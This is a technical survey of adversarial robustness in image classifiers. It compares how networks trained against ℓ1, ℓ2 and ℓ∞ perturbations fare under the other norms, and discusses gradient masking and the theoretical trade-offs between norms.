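People can notice a change without being misled by it, but some small changes do mislead them. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people to label MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Changing about 4% of a digit's pixels to fool people as well as the model cut people's accuracy to 3%. Conversely, a slight rotation or shift can leave an image looking almost the same while moving it far from the original in every norm. A small distance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike. Ordinary attacks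 don't try to mislead people, so the 3% figure shows what the threat model allows, not what PGD typically finds.

### Recent studies of fixed budgets

Limiting a perturbation's ℓ∞ radius does not by itself make it imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels had been altered. Participants spotted ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and those of 4/255 more than half the time, but missed most at 1/255.

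*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a study in which 26 people saw original and perturbed face photographs side by side. They identified the perturbed one 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. The attacks, pictures and questions all differed, so any of them could explain the gap.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that process both images and text, compared four attacks with the same budget of 16 brightness steps. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the rates must average 50%, so they measure only relative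 visibility. Even so, they differ widely for attacks with the same budget.

Removing the norm limit does not make an attack hard to notice. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of "unrestricted" attacks, which have no such limit, and found that people could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones. A high success rate against models did not mean that the changes were hard to see.

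At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the three attacks compare as follows.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change lands | A few values, by large amounts | All values, in proportion to the gradient | Nearly all values, by similar small amounts |
| Visibility | Specks that can stand out at 32 × 32 pixels | Faintest, largely because the radius is small | Faint noise over the whole image |
| Search | Hardest: needs a good choice of values and an exact projection | Easy: rescale the gradient and the perturbation | Easiest: take signs and clip |
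| Weakness exposed | Reliance on a few values | Sensitivity spread unevenly over many values, mainly at larger radii | Many small effects that add up |

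## How defences trained on one norm fare against the others

A network that resists small changes across the whole input may still rely heavily on a few input values, so robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not guarantee robustness to ℓ1 attacks. Researchers test this by training a separate network against attacks under each norm, then attacking every network under all the norms. The results form a matrix, with training norms as rows and attack norms as columns.

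### The 2020 matrix for CIFAR-10

Maini and colleagues measured such a matrix in 2020 as a baseline for their own method of training on several norms. They attacked the first 1000 test images, in most cases with ten random restarts, and counted an image as robust under a norm only if every attack for that norm failed:

- for ℓ∞, two implementations of PGD, the single sign step, and a version of PGD with momentum;
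- for ℓ2, eight attacks, including two implementations of PGD and the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original using only the network's answers;
- for ℓ1, their own PGD, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks), and the gradient-free Pointwise Attack.

The radii were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
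|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network nearly matches the ℓ2-trained one under ℓ2 attacks, which are weak at a radius of 0.5, but it fails on most images under ℓ1. The ℓ2-trained network loses less when the norm changes and has the highest accuracy against all attacks together. (The 50.7% should be slightly lower, because a separate table gives 50.3% for PGD alone.)

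The low figures in such a matrix are more reliable than the high ones, because a weak attack can only overstate a network's robustness. For example, the 46.6% for the ℓ2-trained network under ℓ1 comes from attacks that predate ℓ1-AutoAttack, and a stronger attack would probably have lowered it.

### Why the ℓ1-trained network failed under its own norm

This network kept 69.1% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack used in its training, but only 35.5% under random specks and 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. An attack that follows a useful gradient should easily beat random specks, so this is a case of gradient masking.

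Other gradient attacks were much stronger than Maini and colleagues' own PGD on the same network. Under ℓ∞, their PGD left the network with 29.8% accuracy, a single sign step left 12.7%, and the PGD from Foolbox, a public library of attacks, left 0.6%. Under ℓ2, their PGD left 28.9%, and DDN, a gradient-based minimum-norm attack, left 0.1%. The gradients were therefore still useful to an attacker, and much of the apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

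A similar problem could have hidden the difference between the ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks. Their own ℓ∞ PGD attack left the ℓ2-trained network with 48.4% accuracy, only two points below the ℓ∞-trained one. Foolbox's PGD lowered the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy to 28.5%. If they had used only their own attack, they could have concluded that ℓ2 training protects against ℓ∞ attacks almost as well as ℓ∞ training does.

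Training on ℓ1 may still work, despite the failure of this one network. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks at smaller radii, 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.84 for ℓ1, using an ℓ1 attack that varied how many values it changed.

| Trained on | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

Here each network is the best under its own norm. ℓ1 training also transfers to ℓ∞ much better than ℓ∞ training transfers to ℓ1.

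The gradient-based attack SLIDE reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ1 accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left it at 52.7%. Gradient masking therefore does not explain the low ℓ1 accuracy, since SLIDE found real errors by following the gradients.

### MNIST and the threshold filters

Maini and colleagues report larger differences between norms on MNIST, using radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2.0 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1.

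| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| ℓ2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |

Each network again does best under the norm it trained on, but gradient attacks alone would have made the ℓ∞-trained network (first row) look much more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Its accuracy was 61.8% under ℓ1 PGD but fell to 5.3% with the Pointwise Attack, and was 68.8% under ℓ2 PGD but fell to 18.2% with the Boundary Attack.

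Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in their own ℓ∞-trained network. Under ℓ1, its accuracy was 66.9% against SLIDE and 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack. Under ℓ2, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD and 14.0% against the Boundary Attack.

They traced the cause to the first layer of the network. Almost all of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight followed by a ReLU, so each of them acts as a threshold on one pixel at a time. In a published network by Mądry and colleagues, one of these filters is approximately

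1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3)

where x is the brightness of a pixel. Most MNIST pixels are black, so x = 0 and the filter's output is 0. An ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 0.3 can raise x to at most 0.3, where the output is still 0. The threshold thus removes the effect of every allowed change to a black pixel, which is why ℓ∞ training favours it.

An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and the filter's output at each rises from 0 to about 0.94. However, the filter's slope at x = 0 is zero, so the gradient contains no information from this filter about which pixels to change. An attack that follows the gradient can use only the weak signals from the small-weight filters.

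A gradient-free attack avoids this problem because it tries large changes and checks whether the model's prediction changes. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images, it looked like a staircase. The successful gradient-free perturbations were at right angles to the directions PGD had explored.

Li and colleagues had earlier attributed this to the network's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would hamper ℓ∞ attacks too, yet PGD works well there. Thresholds explain the difference, because an ℓ∞ attack never crosses them, so the loss it climbs is flat but smooth.

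Maini and colleagues also found threshold filters in their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network but none in the ℓ1-trained or ℓ2-trained ones. They caution that the number of these filters doesn't predict how badly a network masks its gradients, since a network with more of them can do better against gradient-free attacks.

Gradient masking can reverse the ranking of two defences. Under ℓ2 PGD, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy and their ℓ2-trained network 74.7%, so the ℓ∞-trained network looked slightly more robust. Against all their ℓ2 attacks, accuracy fell to 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained one. The ℓ2-trained network could have reduced its training loss further by learning thresholds, but training converged to a solution that also withstands other ℓ2 attacks.

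Thresholding has a similar effect in a different kind of classifier. Schott and colleagues built an MNIST model called ABS, which learns a separate generative model for each digit. They also built a version that first turns every pixel black or white. In the figures that Maini and colleagues quote, thresholding raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 80% to 39%. The ℓ2 radius was 1.5 instead of 2.0, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table above.

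Thresholds are less useful on colour photographs, where many pixel values lie between the extremes and a small change can push some of them across any threshold the network learns. This may be why gradient attacks worked on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

### Thirty newer networks

In a broader comparison, Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks under ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values a perturbation changes. They used 1000 images for each combination of network and norm. Grouping their CIFAR-10 results by training norm gives a new matrix of robust accuracy under their largest attack ensemble at the standard radii.

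| Trained on | Networks | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11 | 4.4–15.4% | 58.3–70.3% | 51.2–67.9% |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 27.1–43.6% | 70.4–77.1% | 30.1–44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 1 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 2 | 0.0–0.3% | 0.9–7.4% | 0.0% |

The table omits a twelfth ℓ∞-trained network, by Stutz and colleagues, which scored zero under all three norms. It relies on rejecting inputs when its confidence is low, and rejections don't count as successes in this test.

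In every column, the most accurate network was the one trained on that column's norm. The ℓ1-trained network, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, keeps 51.7% accuracy at the radius where the 2020 network kept 7.9%. The ℓ∞-trained networks remain very weak against ℓ1 attacks, although their ℓ∞ accuracy has risen well above the 2020 level.

Besides their training norm, these networks differ in many ways, including size, training data and age. Two pairs come closer to a controlled comparison. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained one ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ2 attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues also released a network for each of these two norms.

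| Network | Trained on | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ2 | 27.1% | 70.4% | 30.1% |

In both pairs, the ℓ2-trained network does better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 and worse under ℓ∞. In the first pair, it gains 39 points under ℓ1 and loses 13 under ℓ∞, while in the second it gains 22 and loses 21.

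Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's ℓ2-trained network also has the highest worst-norm accuracy of all 20, at 43.6%. The network trained on all three norms reaches 36.0%, but it comes from Maini and colleagues' 2020 work, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of training on several norms today.

Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles contain only gradient attacks, so masked gradients could make a network look more robust than it is. Their AutoAttack results help check for this, because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. At the standard radii, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was never more than 0.9 points below that under the largest ensemble, for any of the 30 networks and three norms. Hidden errors as large as those in the 2020 MNIST results are therefore unlikely, unless Square Attack missed them too.

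### Ranking whole robustness curves

The results in a matrix at fixed radii depend on which radii are chosen, so Scionis and colleagues also compared whole curves of robust accuracy against radius. For each image, they found the network that took the largest perturbation to fool. Their "defence frontier" is the curve of an imaginary network that matches the best network on every image. A real network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier, so 100% would mean that no other network in the pool did better on any image.

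The table gives the resulting ranks for six of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Trained on | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
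| Zhong and colleagues | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

No network ranks first under more than one norm. The network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under the other three norms. The network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ranks second under ℓ0, which it was not trained on, but only 15th under ℓ∞.

Networks that are robust to ℓ0 attacks are often robust to ℓ1 attacks too, since both norms allow large changes to a few values. The ℓ0-trained network by Zhong and colleagues is an exception, falling from first under ℓ0 to 18th under ℓ1. An ℓ1 attack can also spread its budget over many small changes, and training against attacks that change a fixed number of values apparently doesn't protect against that.

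The ranks also depend on the radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the network by Maini and colleagues keeps 58.9% accuracy, while an ℓ∞-trained network by Wang and colleagues keeps 70.3%. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger radius, and over the whole range the Maini network scores slightly higher, at 60.4% to 59.5%. Under ℓ∞, the network by Gowal and colleagues ranks third at a radius of 8/255 but has the best curve overall.

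Scoring the whole curve avoids choosing one radius, but it gives weight to radii where the changes may be plainly visible. The score also depends on which networks are in the pool, so adding one that is very robust under ℓ1 would lower the others' ℓ1 scores even though their behaviour had not changed.

### ImageNet networks that rank well under every norm

All ten ImageNet networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but their accuracy under the other norms varies widely. Three networks by Singh and colleagues rank in the top four under each of ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. At an ℓ1 radius of 40, these three keep between 34.6% and 40.7% accuracy. Two others, one a vision transformer by Debenedetti and colleagues, keep 36.1% and 32.0%, and the remaining five keep at most 8.1%.

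Tramèr and Boneh mention an earlier ImageNet study by Kang and colleagues, which found that networks trained on one kind of perturbation were not robust to others. The newer results show that the training norm alone doesn't determine how much robustness carries over. Architecture and the training recipe plausibly matter too, but Scionis and colleagues did not test them separately.

Part of the difference from CIFAR-10 may come from the radii. On CIFAR-10, the linear gains under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ match when about 383 values, or 12% of the image, matter equally. With ImageNet radii of 40 and 4/255, they match at 2550 values, or 1.7% of a 224 × 224 photograph. The ℓ1 attack is therefore stronger on ImageNet only when the gradient is concentrated in a much smaller share of the image.

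The ℓ2 radius of 3 is comparatively large, and ℓ2 attacks leave all ten networks with lower accuracy than ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks do.

The pool also contains no ImageNet network trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2. The three leaders are the best of the ℓ∞-trained networks compared, and a network trained on ℓ1 might beat them by a wide margin under ℓ1 attacks.

### Other benchmarks across norms

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms. Accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞, and ℓ1 was the weakest norm in the profiles of four representative networks. The direction agrees with the results above, but the size of the drop is doubtful for several reasons:

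- EAD was the only ℓ1 attack, and the ℓ2 attacks were DeepFool and C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner.
- The tests covered ℓ1 radii from 1 to 10, but the paper doesn't give the radius behind the 23.5 points.
- It also gives no number of test images for these attacks.
- The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives 11.2 points for that gap.

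The true drop at the standard radii is probably much larger. Across the 11 ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in Scionis and colleagues' matrix, accuracy averages 51 points lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞.

Auto-ART also screens networks for gradient masking before running the attacks. One check raises a warning when the average length of the input gradient is above 0.1. A network whose gradients have vanished would pass this check, although vanishing gradients are a common form of masking. Another check compares white-box attacks with black-box ones, which is closer to the test that exposed the MNIST networks.

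Talluri also summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the norm, because the attacks also varied in strength.

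## Whether the trade-off between norms is unavoidable

When a network resists attacks under one norm but not another, the cause may be inadequate training or the data itself. Tramèr and Boneh described a two-class problem on which no classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, although resisting either alone is easy. Experiments on photographs show a milder conflict, in which joint training keeps most, but not all, of the robustness under each norm.

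### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values, or features:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

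With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 0.977, the strong feature is as useful as the weak ones together, and a classifier that combines them is right about 99% of the time.

The theorem concerns two attacks:

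- an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η = 0.04, which can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.02y to −0.02y;
- an ℓ1 attack of radius 2, which can change x₀ from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1.

The ℓ∞ attack moves x₀ by at most 0.04, far too little to change its sign. The ℓ1 attack lowers the sum of the weak features by at most 2, from a mean of 200. Three simple classifiers have the following accuracies.

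| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Average over both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for every classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2. The error rate against an attacker who picks the better attack for each input can't be lower than this average, so it is also at least 1/2. They call such a pair of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

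### Why no classifier can beat a guess

Let G⁺ and G⁻ be the distributions of x₀ for the labels +1 and −1, and let H⁺ and H⁻ be the distributions of the weak features. An unperturbed example with label +1 comes from (G⁺, H⁺). The strong and weak features are independent given the label, so an attacker can change one part without affecting the other.

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. Examples with label +1 now come from (G⁺, H⁻), and those with label −1 from (G⁻, H⁺).
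2. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀. Examples with label +1 now come from (G⁻, H⁺), and those with label −1 from (G⁺, H⁻).
3. An input from (G⁺, H⁻) may therefore have label +1 and an ℓ∞ perturbation, or label −1 and an ℓ1 perturbation. The two cases have the same distribution, so nothing in the input distinguishes them.
4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs from (G⁺, H⁻), and b the same probability for (G⁻, H⁺). Its accuracy is ½(a + 1 − b) under the ℓ∞ attack and ½(b + 1 − a) under the ℓ1 attack.
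5. These accuracies add up to 1, so their average is 1/2. A stronger attack within the same radii can only lower it.

More training data or a larger network would not help, because the proof covers every function of the input.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of dual norms, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2. Reversing all d weak features takes a perturbation with an ℓp norm of 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2). With α = 2 and d = 10,000, this is 400 under ℓ1 and 0.04 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2 it is 4 for any d, so adding weak features doesn't make them easier or harder to reverse.

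### How much depends on the radii

The two radii are just large enough to reverse the features. With an ℓ1 radius below 1, x₀ would keep its sign, and a classifier that used only x₀ would be right 97.7% of the time under both attacks. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the sum of the weak features would keep a mean of 100y, and its sign would match the label 84% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack and more often under the ℓ1 attack.

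Tramèr and Boneh give an example of their own that is closer to the limit. They reduce the ℓ∞ radius by a quarter, to 0.03 when d = 10,000, and raise the ℓ1 radius to 3. Their classifier takes the sign of

3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d)(x₁ + … + x_d)

For label +1, the second term has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The ℓ1 attack can change the first term from 3 to −3, but no further, however much it changes x₀. The ℓ∞ attack can lower the second term by 6. Under either attack, the classifier is right roughly when the unperturbed second term is above 3, which happens about 69% of the time. Allowing for cases where x₀ was wrong before the attack, the classifier's error rate against both attacks is about 33%.

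(Tramèr and Boneh state a bound of 35% for every d from 200 upwards. Their proof assumes that the attacker spends 2 units on x₀, but just over 1 is enough to change its sign, which leaves more for the weak features. With that correction, the bound holds for this classifier only from about d = 750.)

No linear classifier can do this. A linear classifier that withstands two perturbations also withstands every weighted average of them. One such average uses a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to bring the mean of every weak feature to zero, which leaves no information about the label. The classifier above is nonlinear because of the step in sign(x₀), so it can withstand the two original attacks without having to withstand their averages.

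### Which features each norm favours

The conflict arises because a feature can be robust under one norm and fragile under another. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves a related result about a classifier's weights. If the two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ, the best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attack uses a soft-thresholded version of μ as its weights. The threshold is the attack's radius, so features whose means are smaller in magnitude than the radius get zero weight.

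When the classes are equally common and the noise is the same in every direction, we can also find the best weights for the other norms. The attacker can move the two means toward each other by any perturbation in the ball, and does the most damage by bringing them as close together as possible. That perturbation is the projection of μ onto the ball, so the best weights point along the remaining difference, μ minus its projection.

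For μ = (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0), this gives

| Attack | Projection of μ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2, radius 0.55 | (0.45, −0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.45, −0.3, 0.1, 0) |
| ℓ1, radius 1 | (0.65, −0.35, 0, 0) | (0.25, −0.25, 0.2, 0) |

The ℓ∞-robust classifier relies mostly on the strongest feature and ignores the third. The ℓ1-robust classifier limits the weight of the two strongest features and keeps the third at nearly the same weight. The ℓ2-robust classifier's weights are proportional to μ.

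Although deep networks are not linear, a plausible reason that ℓ∞ training leaves them vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks is that it rewards reliance on a few strong features, which an ℓ1 attack can change.

### Features that survive both attacks

Photographs may contain features that withstand both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose two classes differ by 0.5 in the brightness of the same 100 values. To make the classes indistinguishable on those values, the attacker must move each one by 0.25. This perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 25, about twice the usual radius of 12, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255. A classifier could therefore rely on this feature under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's problem has no such feature, because its one strong feature occupies a single value and the others are weak.

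Object shapes probably provide such features. The theorem applies to any classifier, including a person, so if people can still name the objects in photographs under both kinds of perturbation, joint robustness well above chance must be possible for those photographs.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and that such theorems do not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the simple distribution. On this view, the trade-off comes partly from which features the networks learn, and better training could reduce it.

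### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein approached the problem from the other side in 2019, by asking how much protection ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness gives against the norms in between. For an affine classifier, the answer follows from the convex hull of the two balls. They also proved a version for ReLU networks, which are affine within separate regions of the input space:

1. Find the ℓ1 distance from the image to the nearest boundary, counting both the edges of its region and the decision boundaries within it. Call this ρ₁.
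2. Find the corresponding ℓ∞ distance, ρ∞.
3. Put ρ₁ and ρ∞ into the convex-hull formula in place of the two radii. The result is a guaranteed radius for any norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

For example, if ρ₁ = 3 and ρ∞ = 0.01, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 3/√300 ≈ 0.17. Training with a penalty that pushes the boundaries away from the training images under both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms then produced the first networks with non-trivial provable robustness under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once. However, the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

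In 2022, Croce and Hein replaced the proof with adversarial training so that they could handle larger networks. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training or E-AT, never uses an ℓ2 attack, because the usual ℓ2 ball fits inside the hull. To fine-tune a network that is already robust under one norm, E-AT works as follows:

1. For each batch of training images, choose either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random. The probability of each norm is proportional to the network's recent training error under attacks of that norm.
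2. Run APGD under the chosen norm, with ten steps on CIFAR-10.
3. Update the network's weights on the perturbed images.
4. Continue for three passes through the training data, or epochs, on CIFAR-10 and for one on ImageNet.

E-AT chooses between the norms at random, but is more likely to choose the one under which the network has the higher error. If the error is 92% under ℓ1 and 52% under ℓ∞, it chooses ℓ1 for about 64% of batches. Because E-AT runs one attack per batch, it takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

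Croce and Hein started from a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks and compared E-AT with methods that use all three norms. SAT picks one of the three at random for each batch. Maximum training and MSD compare all three, so they take longer. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages over five runs at the standard radii.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
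| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | – |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Maximum | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three epochs of E-AT raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. MSD's union accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference is within the variation between runs. As the convex-hull argument predicts, E-AT also raised ℓ2 accuracy without training on any ℓ2 perturbations. It reached 68.1%, close to the 68.7% of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ℓ2 alone.

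The starting network matters, however. Fine-tuning a normally trained network with E-AT gave it uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of 255, 2 and 4/255, one epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%. The model's ℓ1 accuracy rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4% and its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

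### The size of the trade-off on real images

Without a trade-off, one network could match the best specialised network for each norm. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the lowest of the specialised accuracies, provided the attacks succeeded on the same images. The gap between this limit and the best union accuracy from joint training roughly measures the trade-off.

| CIFAR-10 networks | Specialised, ℓ∞ | Specialised, ℓ1 | Ceiling for the union | Jointly trained, union |
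|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, smaller radii | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| Croce and Hein, ResNet-18 from scratch | 48.1% | 59.5% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| Croce and Hein, large network, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 51.2% |

Maximum training produced the joint results in the first two rows, and E-AT produced the one in the third. The shortfall is about 5 points in the first row, about 4 in the second, and 14 in the third, which uses a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues. E-AT lowered that network's ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points, to 54.3%, and reached 58.3% under ℓ1, whereas fine-tuning it on ℓ1 alone reached 70.2%. The trade-off remained on the larger network, although three epochs of fine-tuning may be too few for a fair comparison, since Croce and Hein found that longer fine-tuning kept improving union accuracy.

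Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they were large enough to fit both attacks. The shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

These shortfalls are far smaller than the theorem would require if it applied to CIFAR-10. A classifier that always predicts the same class is right on 10% of images, while the large network withstands attacks in all three norms on 51%.

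### How the two theorems fit together

Croce and Hein's theorem shows that a classifier that withstands both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also withstands attacks in the norms between them. It doesn't show that such a classifier exists. On Tramèr and Boneh's data, no classifier withstands both attacks on more than half of the inputs, so the theorem guarantees little robustness under other norms.

The convex hull also shows why no linear classifier can do better than guessing under both attacks at their radii. With d = 10,000, the centre of the +1 class is at about (1, 0.02, …, 0.02). This point is halfway between (2, 0, …, 0), which the ℓ1 attack allows, and (0, 0.04, …, 0.04), which the ℓ∞ attack allows. The centre is therefore inside the hull, and no difference between the classes remains after projection. For two normal distributions with means μ and −μ, a linear classifier can do better than guessing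 under both attacks exactly when μ lies outside the hull. With smaller radii or stronger features, μ would lie outside.

### Newer theory and results

Later theory explains parts of the trade-off but doesn't settle how large it must be on real images. For a small attack radius ε, *TaFD* (2026) approximates the average loss under an ℓp attack as the clean loss plus ε times the average dual norm of the gradient. Training on ℓ∞ attacks therefore penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and training on ℓ1 attacks penalises its ℓ∞ norm.

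Shrinking the whole gradient reduces both penalties, so the expansion alone doesn't force a conflict. A conflict appears if the gradient needs a minimum length to separate the classes. At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, and ignoring the box constraint, a gradient with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can have an ℓ∞ penalty as low as 0.03 or an ℓ1 penalty as low as 0.22, but the larger of the two is never below the hull radius of about 0.61. A network trained for one norm can thus reach a much lower penalty than one trained for both. *TaFD* proves an incompatibility theorem between ℓp attacks and colour changes, but the theorem doesn't cover two ℓp norms.

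*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) studies networks whose robustness can be proved. It derives an upper bound on the union objective from the safety margins under each norm, and finds that the trade-off worsens when the margins for different norms are distributed differently. Its training method brings those distributions closer together. The upper bound can justify this method, but showing that some loss is unavoidable would require a lower bound.

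Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified transformer can fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and still have low robust error on new data, provided the signal is strong enough and the perturbation radius is moderate. They state the theorem for ℓ2 and extend it to other norms by converting between norms, so each guarantee covers one attack at a time.

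In Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks produce the same overall distribution of inputs, so no detector could tell which attack had occurred. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows a more hopeful case, with a proof that different attacks produce different distributions on another toy task. Where that holds, a system could identify the attack and pass the input to a network specialised for it, though an attacker could then try to fool the detector as well.

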